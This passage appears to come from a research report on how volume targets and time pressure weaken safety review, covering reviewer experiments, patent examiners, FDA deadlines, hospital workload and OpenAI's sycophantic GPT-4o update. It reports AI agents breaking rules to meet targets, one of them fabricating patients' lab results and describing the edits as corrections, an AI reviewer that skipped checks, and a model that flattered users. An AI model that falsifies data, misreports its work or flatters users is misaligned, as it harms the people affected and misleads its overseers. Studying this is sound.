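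Rosbach and colleagues counted how often participants moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown, so by this measure time pressure did not make people accept more wrong outputs. But when they did accept one, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Under time pressure, participants' average reliance on the AI also rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

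The AI still helped on average. Without it, participants' estimates were off by 13.6 points when they had time and 15.3 when they did not. With it, the figures were 11.7 and 12.2, so people in a hurry with AI did better than people with time but no AI. Part of the gain could come from practice, since everyone did the unaided round first. If average accuracy is what matters, a company might reasonably conclude that AI allows it to shorten reviews. But the rare large errors got worse, and a safety team usually cares more about those than about the average.

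With only 19 cases on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in how often people accept wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from a high caseload. A ten-second timer does not reproduce the fatigue of working through a long queue, or the temptation to save time on easy cases for hard ones.

Earlier results on time pressure conflict, and whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own may explain some of the conflict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the recommendation when they had more time. People in a hurry may stick with whatever came first. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate was on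 the screen from the start, so hurrying would favour the AI. A company that wants independent judgement from busy reviewers could ask for their view before showing them the AI's, though this takes longer.

### When errors are rare

A volume target may rise as the AI improves, so that reviewers see more outputs but a smaller share of them are faulty. Research on medical images suggests that faults are easier to miss when they are rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Adding reviewers does not always solve the problem. Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because all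 of them leaned towards answering "no".

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also saw test images mixed in with these, and learned the right answer after each one. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the test images for some users and 50% for others. Users in the 20% groups missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Those in the 50% groups missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

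The researchers also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no, and corrected the answers statistically using the test images. When 20% of the test images were positive, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

These people labelled images without a time limit and did not check AI output, so the miss rates do not carry over to safety review. The experiment does suggest that planting errors among real cases, which Naito proposed as a way of measuring review, can also improve review if reviewers learn what they missed. But if half the test cases are faulty, reviewers may become more alert than in ordinary work, and the test will overstate what they normally catch. More false alarms also take up review time. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty,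 a rise of ten percentage points in the false-alarm rate means reviewers must re-examine 99 more sound outputs.

### Aids for reviewers

Several recent experiments tested tools that might help people find errors in less time, with mixed results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of showing people how uncertain an AI was about its answers. When each answer had a single uncertainty rating, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. Participants also checked wrong answers more often than correct ones when each relation stated in an answer had its own rating, but not when individual words or word fragments were rated. Such ratings could help a team with a coverage ratio below one choose what to check, although more searching does not guarantee that people find the error.

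In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Those who had help from a second AI model, a language model, were much worse at spotting the wrong answers than those who had only the source document. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed what a task required and what an AI agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved would raise the coverage ratio, but the extra confidence could tempt a manager to cut review further.

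Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether review has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code without visible signs of failure. Many were highly confident while missing these faults, often because they had run only generic checks.

Reviewers may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% when the AI was right. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers flag would overestimate how many it prevents.

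### AI agents with a target and a safety rule

Automated review avoids fatigue and can expand with computing power, but the software that does it may also be given a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents in 40 simulated workplaces where a performance target conflicts with a safety, legal or ethical rule. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. An agent running MiniMax's M2.7 model replaced the other 25 patients' laboratory results with invented values that made them appear eligible, and described the changes as corrections.

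Each scenario has one version in which the user says the agent must reach the result and another in which the user only mentions the benefits of reaching it. Four AI models judge whether the agent intentionally broke a rule to improve its result. A 2026 revision of the benchmark covers 12 newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Across all the pairs of runs, agents broke a rule only slightly more often when the user demanded the result (34%) than when the user only mentioned its benefits (29%).

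Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that newer models were not reliably safer. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The two clearest changes were increases, from 40% to 63% for Grok and from 6% to 21% for GPT. A company that replaces the model behind an automated reviewer would have to test the reviewer again. Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of the violations. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations identified at least 82% of their violations as unethical.

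The benchmark's main weakness as evidence on targets is that both versions of every scenario include one, so it can't be used to measure how often the same agents would break the same rules without a target. Many of the targets also concern a test result or an audit instead of volume. The researchers deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, and no person verified the AI judges' scores. Li and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a stress test and do not use it to estimate how often agents misbehave in real workplaces.

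An automated reviewer can also fail when it is told that errors are rarer than they are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed draft briefs and could look up figures before passing a brief to a client. When the researchers told it the true error rate of 30%, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When they told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so it was able to find the errors but checked too little. Based on the times the researchers had assigned, skipping checks saved 21 minutes a draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

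The agents in both studies could have followed the rule or looked up the figure. They had no backlog and had lost no colleagues, so a staff shortage does not explain the results. The results matter to a company that lets software approve product changes, as Meta has done with some launch decisions. Such a company could have a coverage ratio well above one and still get poor review if the software's instructions reward approvals or describe errors as rare, and hiring more people elsewhere would not fix that. The company could keep volume targets out of the reviewing model's instructions, prevent the model from editing the records it checks, and test it with planted errors.

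### The decision that experimenters make for the company

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how much time people had, what they earned or what instructions an AI agent received. The results give good reason to think pace and goals can change how carefully people and machines check, though the size of the change depends heavily on the task. In a company, executives make those decisions, and the experiments cannot show how executives will respond to a higher volume target.

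A company could test part of this itself by raising the target for randomly chosen product teams while leaving their managers free to ask for more reviewers. If review hours per launch stayed the same in those teams, the first link, from higher targets to less review time, would not hold there, however badly people perform with half the time.

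## Natural experiments: patent examiners, drug reviewers and hospital staff

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes conditions for some people and not others, and the researchers compare the results. For example, a legislature might impose a deadline on an agency, or an employer might allow staff fewer hours for the same task once they reach a certain grade. The people studied are doing their real jobs, often over many years, which an experiment with a ten-second countdown can't reproduce. But because nobody assigned the change at random, it may have come with higher pay, lighter supervision or harder cases, and researchers have to rule out each of these as the cause.

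### Patent examiners who lose hours with each promotion

An examiner at the US Patent Office searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to see whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't give a reason to refuse it has to grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time will therefore tend to err towards granting.

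The patent office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study how having less time affects examiners' decisions. They matched 1.4 million applications, received since March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to the staff records of about 9,000 examiners, and compared each examiner's decisions across grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a unit, so promotion should not bring easier cases.

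The table shows the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the share of applications that examiners granted across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | The same, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
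| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall. As their hours fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The lowest estimate comes from a small group of examiners who went through every promotion during the study.

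They also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners rather than applicants found about 55% of the prior art cited in a patent, and this share fell by a modest 4 percentage points from grade 7 to grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman call the measure crude, and it covers only applications that ended in a patent. Rejections for obviousness also fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of all rejections. These take the most time, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why combining them would have been obvious.

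Senior examiners have more experience as well as fewer hours per application, and experience alone might lead them to recognise more inventions that deserve a patent. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the two effects because examiners don't all wait the same number of years for promotion, especially from grade 12 upwards. The grant rate jumped on promotion to grade 14 and then declined, and after nine years at that grade it was about 7 points lower than at the start. If experience made examiners more generous, the rate should have kept rising within the grade. Examiners apparently learned to build better rejections, but each promotion left them less time to do so. The decline also counts against higher pay as the cause, since examiners continue to get raises within a grade without losing hours.

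Signing authority is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in the grant rate. Junior examiners need a senior colleague to approve their decisions. At grade 13 they can earn the right to sign first decisions alone, and at grade 14 they can sign all decisions alone. The last two promotions therefore bring both less time and less oversight. The grant rate had already risen by 13.5 percentage points before either promotion, or by 5 points after controlling for experience, so the change in authority can't explain the whole rise. It could still explain more than half of the rise that remains after controlling for experience.

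Obviousness rejections fell the most, while rejections for ineligible subject matter, which require no search, did not fall at all, as would be expected if examiners were short of time. Supervisors might also have informally relaxed their oversight as examiners rose through the lower grades, but Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who were slacking would have had no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections.

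The patent schedule cuts examiners' allotted hours in steps of roughly 8% to 13%, so it provides better evidence about the effect of small cuts than the radiologists' doubled speed. In the simpler estimate, each step added about three percentage points to the grant rate. After accounting for experience, the first two promotions made little difference and the last two made the most. Errors may rise faster when time is already short, or lighter supervision may have added to them.

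Showing that the extra patents were mistakes is harder. Frakes and Wasserman assume that an examiner with enough time usually decides correctly, and they look for signs of poor quality in what happened to the patents later. Owners have to pay fees to keep a patent in force. They were 22 percentage points less likely to pay after four years for patents from grade 14 examiners than for patents from grade 7 examiners, and 42 points less likely after eight.

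The extra patents alone cannot explain the eight-year fall in renewals. By the study's figures, they make up only about a quarter of the patents that grade 14 examiners granted, so even if owners had renewed none of them, the renewal rate could have dropped by at most about 26 points. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the mix of applications or the quality of the patents that examiners would have granted anyway. Renewal also measures commercial value rather than validity, and an invalid patent can earn its owner a lot of money. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that examiners reviewed less thoroughly than that the public was harmed.

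The results suggest that the office cut experienced examiners' hours faster than the examiners gained speed, though some reduction was reasonable because they probably do need less time per case. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had the hours of grade 7. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that a practised reviewer, or one with better tools, can handle twice the launches.

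### Drug reviewers and the approaching deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies began to pay fees that the agency could spend on reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to review nine out of ten new drugs on time. The limit was 12 months (later ten) for standard drugs and six months for priority drugs, which promised a significant advance over existing treatments. If the agency missed its deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff.

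Congress had thus tied faster decisions to a bigger review budget, much as AI companies say that growth will pay for safety work. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although some of that growth may have come before the fees. If targets could harm review only by causing a shortage of staff, this arrangement should have been fairly safe.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the last two months before its deadline. For drugs approved in those two months, the odds of a later withdrawal on safety grounds were 5.5 times as high as for other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). These intervals are wide enough to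 be consistent with either a small effect or a very large one. Review length alone did not predict problems, so the study is evidence against rushing at the end of a review, not against fast review in general.

The FDA objected at once. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation centre, rejected the suggestion that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, the centre's deputy director, also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near the deadline was normal and not a sign of unusual haste.

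Carpenter corrected the data that July. As KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports, he accepted that the original study contained mistakes, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but replied that the FDA's records had missed some too. He also released the raw data. In the new count, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others, a slightly narrower gap than the original 14% and 3%.

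Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two sides do seem to have classified drugs differently, since only 88 of Carpenter's 314 drugs were near a deadline, while Throckmorton put the vast majority there. Their disagreement over dates could therefore decide the result.

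Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using records of 1,034 drugs going back to 1950. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen almost twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. When the deadline for standard drugs went from twelve months to ten, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. Little except the deadline could plausibly explain that shift, which makes this the firmest finding in the dispute.

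The safety results come from 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 onwards. Approval in the last two months was associated with 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, so the larger sample did little to narrow the estimated size of the effect. Drugs approved in those two months also had more safety alerts, but manufacturers did not discontinue particular dosage forms of them significantly more often.

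One alternative explanation is that the FDA leaves its most doubtful drugs until the deadline forces a decision, in which case those drugs would be riskier even if reviewed without time pressure. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs with similar characteristics to limit this bias, and the near-deadline drugs did not do significantly better in any of their analyses. They acknowledge that unrecorded differences could remain.

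A rushed review might do harm even when approving the drug is the right decision, because the FDA settles the drug's label, with its warnings and instructions for safe use, at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications at that stage. The agency also consulted outside advisory committees less often once deadlines applied. The evidence that it skipped them more often just before a deadline is weaker, since only one of two analyses found a significant difference.

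Missed safety problems in drugs can harm many people. Each safety withdrawal in the study was associated with almost 30,000 more reports of adverse events involving a death. Doctors and manufacturers file these reports when they suspect a drug caused harm, and many events go unreported, so Carpenter and colleagues do not treat the figure as a count of deaths caused by withdrawn drugs, let alone by deadlines. They also acknowledge that faster approval may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

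Reviewers may rush even without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made almost 19% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, and before Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Official time limits can't explain this pattern because they run from the date of each application, and the FDA's budget year can't because it ends in September. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, after the researchers accounted for the disease and the type of review.

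The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December, and drugs approved in those Decembers had even more adverse effects. This is the closest the drug research comes to studying a volume target. Regulators had no required number of approvals, but they behaved as though they did, and the FDA often cites its output when it asks Congress for money.

Cohen and colleagues estimate, in what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The calculation leaves out the benefits of the drugs. If regulators are normally too cautious, rushed reviews in December could help patients on balance. Cohen and colleagues also cite two articles, one of them by FDA staff, that challenge the 2008 findings on formal deadlines, and the dispute is unresolved.

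The pressure on the FDA's reviewers has since increased. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, though it said that drug reviewers would keep theirs. In June the FDA announced vouchers that promised selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Nobody can judge the effect on safety quickly. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2020 under an older scheme, which accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, and for half of those 36 the first action came more than 2.2 years after approval. The study had no comparison group of ordinary approvals, so it doesn't show whether the scheme made the drugs riskier.

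### Heart surgery in a busy unit

In the patent and drug cases, reviewers had less time for each decision. In a hospital, researchers can also see what happens when the same staff handle more work for days on end. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied 2,740 patients in the heart and chest surgery unit of a large American teaching hospital between 2003 and 2006. They measured load as the share of beds in use, which averaged 78%, and overwork as the amount by which load over the previous week had exceeded its usual level.

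Staff sped up when the unit was full. A 10% rise in load shortened a patient's stay by about 20%, or more than two days from an average of 13. But they could not sustain that pace. If the load had been one percentage point above normal for a week, a newly admitted patient stayed about six hours longer. Tired staff may take longer to decide that a patient can go home, or make errors that take time to correct.

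Patients who arrived after an unusually busy week were also more likely to die in the hospital. After adjusting for age, illness and type of operation, Kc and Terwiesch found that a ten-percentage-point increase in overwork added about 2.2 points to the usual death rate of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, since the odds of death could have risen by as little as 7% or as much as 90%. Ten points is also a larger change than the unit usually saw. The load during a patient's own stay had no significant effect on deaths in the hospital, so the danger seems to have come from accumulated fatigue rather than a crowded ward.

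Hurried discharge did less harm. For each day a patient left early, the odds of dying within 30 days rose by about 14%. Fewer than 1% of discharged patients died in that period, so this is less than one extra death per thousand patients.

A shorter stay might mean only that the hospital did less for each patient. To check whether people work faster under load, Kc and Terwiesch also studied 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients around the hospital. Porters have to complete every trip, so they can't save time by doing only part of the job. When load rose by 20%, trips became about 3% faster, but after four unusually busy hours they slowed down again. The hospital kept no usable record of porters' mistakes, so this part of the study could not measure quality.

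*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later hospital study, found that staff speed up to compensate for a heavy workload only up to a point, after which patients' stays get longer again. Flexible staffing at busy times might have saved the hospitals in that study up to $138 million over 23 months.

The inequality between workload and capacity treats a reviewer's speed as fixed, but hospital staff worked faster at first when their workload rose. A manager who measured a safety team's capacity in the first week of a surge would therefore overestimate what the team could sustain, and the early gain could mislead them as it does managers in the capability trap.

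### From patents, drugs and surgery to AI

The patent study is the best evidence that less time leads to worse review. It follows the same people through several cuts in their review time and includes over a million decisions. The drug and hospital studies measure harm more directly but leave its cause less certain. The hospital study also concerns people who provide treatment, whereas safety reviewers check someone else's work. Kc and Terwiesch leave to future research the question of whether load affects inspectors, such as airport baggage screeners, in the same way.

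None of the three cases shows an executive raising a volume target and then deciding how many reviewers to pay for, so they provide hardly any evidence that volume targets reduce the resources for review. The Patent Office has kept most of its time allowances since 1976, and individual examiners move along a fixed schedule as they are promoted. In the hospital case, the number of surgery patients varied while the number of beds stayed the same. The FDA received more money along with its deadlines.

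The FDA's experience is still a warning to companies that expect growth to pay for safety. Hiring more reviewers raises the average time available, but it doesn't prevent a rush if too many decisions fall due together. The agency's review budget also depended on meeting the deadlines, which gave it a reason to finish on time even when another month might have been useful. A safety team whose budget depends on launch revenue is in a similar position, though usually without such an explicit rule.

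The evidence is mixed on whether harm leads anyone to change the target. In 2010 the Patent Office added two hours to the time allowed for every application, a small increase in fields that allowed 45 hours and a proportionally larger one in fields that allowed ten. The FDA began to follow its review deadlines less strictly in March and April 2008, around the time of the public dispute, but Carpenter and colleagues do not say that the criticism caused the change.

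How far the patent result applies to an AI company depends largely on what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. If a product launches unless someone objects, the reviewer is in the same position as a patent examiner, and less time will probably mean more launches with undetected faults. If a product can't launch without a reviewer's signature, a shortage of time may first cause delays. But the FDA also had to approve each drug before companies could sell it, and its approvals still bunched before the deadline, so requiring a signature does not remove the pressure on reviewers to approve.

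People who review AI models may also find it easier to lower their standards without noticing. A patent examiner applies legal tests that courts have interpreted for decades, and must write down the grounds for a rejection. Standards for how much risk is acceptable from a new model are much less settled, so a hurried reviewer could ask for one fewer test without breaking any rule. But software can take over much of the searching and testing that a patent examiner did by hand. If it halved the time a good review takes, a company could halve its reviewers' hours without repeating the patent result.

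The drug research suggests that a company could use its existing records to compare the incidents that followed launches in the last week of each quarter with those that followed launches in other weeks, adjusting for each product's size and risk. Problems could show up sooner than in the FDA data, because a drug's safety problems often take years to emerge, while a fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may appear within days. The company can also withdraw a faulty update much faster than doctors can move patients to another drug, so a rushed approval may do less lasting damage, unless the fault lets someone steal the model or cause a death before the company finds it.

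## OpenAI: usage goals, testing time and safety teams

Leaked memos, staff interviews and OpenAI's own statements reveal a good deal about what its executives knew and wanted, whereas the patent and drug records reveal little about what managers wanted. However, the OpenAI evidence covers only a handful of decisions, far fewer than those records do. A leaked memo is strong evidence that an executive set a goal and gave a particular reason for it, but weaker evidence of what employees did next. OpenAI's memos, as reporters have described them, contain goals and priorities but no budget for any safety team.

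Interviews fill some of the gaps, though interviewees are not a random sample. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some had been working to make ChatGPT safer and spoke with the company's approval. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Employees whose warnings were ignored have more reason to talk to a reporter than those whose warnings led to a fix, and employees whom the company puts forward are unlikely to complain about staffing. When several people describe the same message or meeting, it very probably happened, but their accounts don't establish how typical it was. If OpenAI had held back ten updates because testers objected and released one despite their objections, reporters would probably have heard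 about the one it released.

For one launch, in April 2025, readers can compare what employees told reporters with a detailed admission from the company itself.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. His colleagues cared whether a demonstration impressed people and did not see why it mattered if anyone used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Neither the reporters nor the company mentions a figure that the April update had to reach, so this was an engagement metric and not yet a volume target.

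The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in such updates the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training shifts the model towards responses that score well. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good.

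A new version then had to pass several kinds of review. Automated tests measured its abilities and behaviour. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

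Engineers had made many candidate versions and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

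OpenAI describes a vaguer objection, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers overrode a specific warning about a known danger, which is harder to excuse than overriding a feeling that nobody had fully explained. Both accounts say the model was launched because the people who had tried it liked it. OpenAI says it weighed the testers' doubts against this response and good test results, and it calls the launch the wrong decision.

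OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

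The earlier version, from late March, was also part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. But the March version was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so the decision to release it cannot account for most of these cases. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis if they had used a less flattering chatbot or no chatbot at all.

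OpenAI was poorly placed to notice harm to its users because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Its leaders first noticed a problem in March, when they received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a unique way. OpenAI withdrew an update within days when users complained loudly, but took months to make a change in response to less visible harm that affected fewer people.

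In the April release, managers gave a metric more weight than an objection. A shortage of reviewers does not explain this, because the tone team had enough time to notice a problem and enough access to managers to report it. More hours of review would have produced the same objection. Staff shortages might have delayed the missing test for sycophancy, but neither account gives that as a reason. The choice between a measured return rate and the team's judgement is close to the situation in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, except that here managers compared the two directly. OpenAI's promised remedy fits this explanation. The company said it would treat flaws in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good.

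The metric strongly influenced how OpenAI trained its models. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote someone who worked on GPT-4o as saying that training on user feedback had given daily use a "wow" bump. According to a longer excerpt of the article, which the blogger ziyunli reproduces under the same title, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on this feedback were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests. Engineers kept relying on user feedback for later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

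### A safer model and a goal for daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and an October update was meant to help it recognise distress. That month, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, though OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

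An OpenAI team under Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of safety systems, analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, these shares equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

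This was a volume target, set only two months after a safety improvement that had made the product less appealing to some people. It also implied more safety work. If weekly use had grown by the same 5% and the rates in Heidecke's sample had held, another 28,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's monitoring would have had to find them too.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it looks at whether they return because this shows they find the product useful. This argument has some merit, because people do return to useful tools, and a count of daily users is the same whether someone stays for ten minutes or ten hours.

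That matters because OpenAI's own research found problems among heavy users. In a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the company analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or lonely and distressed people may use a chatbot more. But the April A/B test weakens OpenAI's defence. HH made people more likely to return each day partly by flattering them, so a rise in daily users does not by itself show that the product has become more useful.

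The reporting on Code Orange does not show that anyone cut a safety team or weakened a safeguard to gain the 5%. Around the same time, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and that adults could soon have erotic conversations with it, because, he said, the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. The new goal may have encouraged those decisions, but user complaints could also explain them, as could some employees' view since 2020 that adults should be free to use the technology as they like.

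Altman went further in December with a "code red". He told staff to spend eight weeks improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. The same kind of signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, though Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that the company freed up staff and computing power by delaying advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents. These are commercial projects, and two of them were supposed to bring in major revenue. The drive for usage therefore took resources from other work at OpenAI, but neither article names a safety project among those delayed. The drive also came too late for the company to reach its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of the year.

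OpenAI did not go back to GPT-4o, its most flattering model, to make up the difference. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was about to retire the model, despite protests from people who felt attached to it and disliked the extra guardrails in its newest model, GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it therefore sacrificed very little growth, and the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required giving up substantial growth.

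### The pledge of computing power

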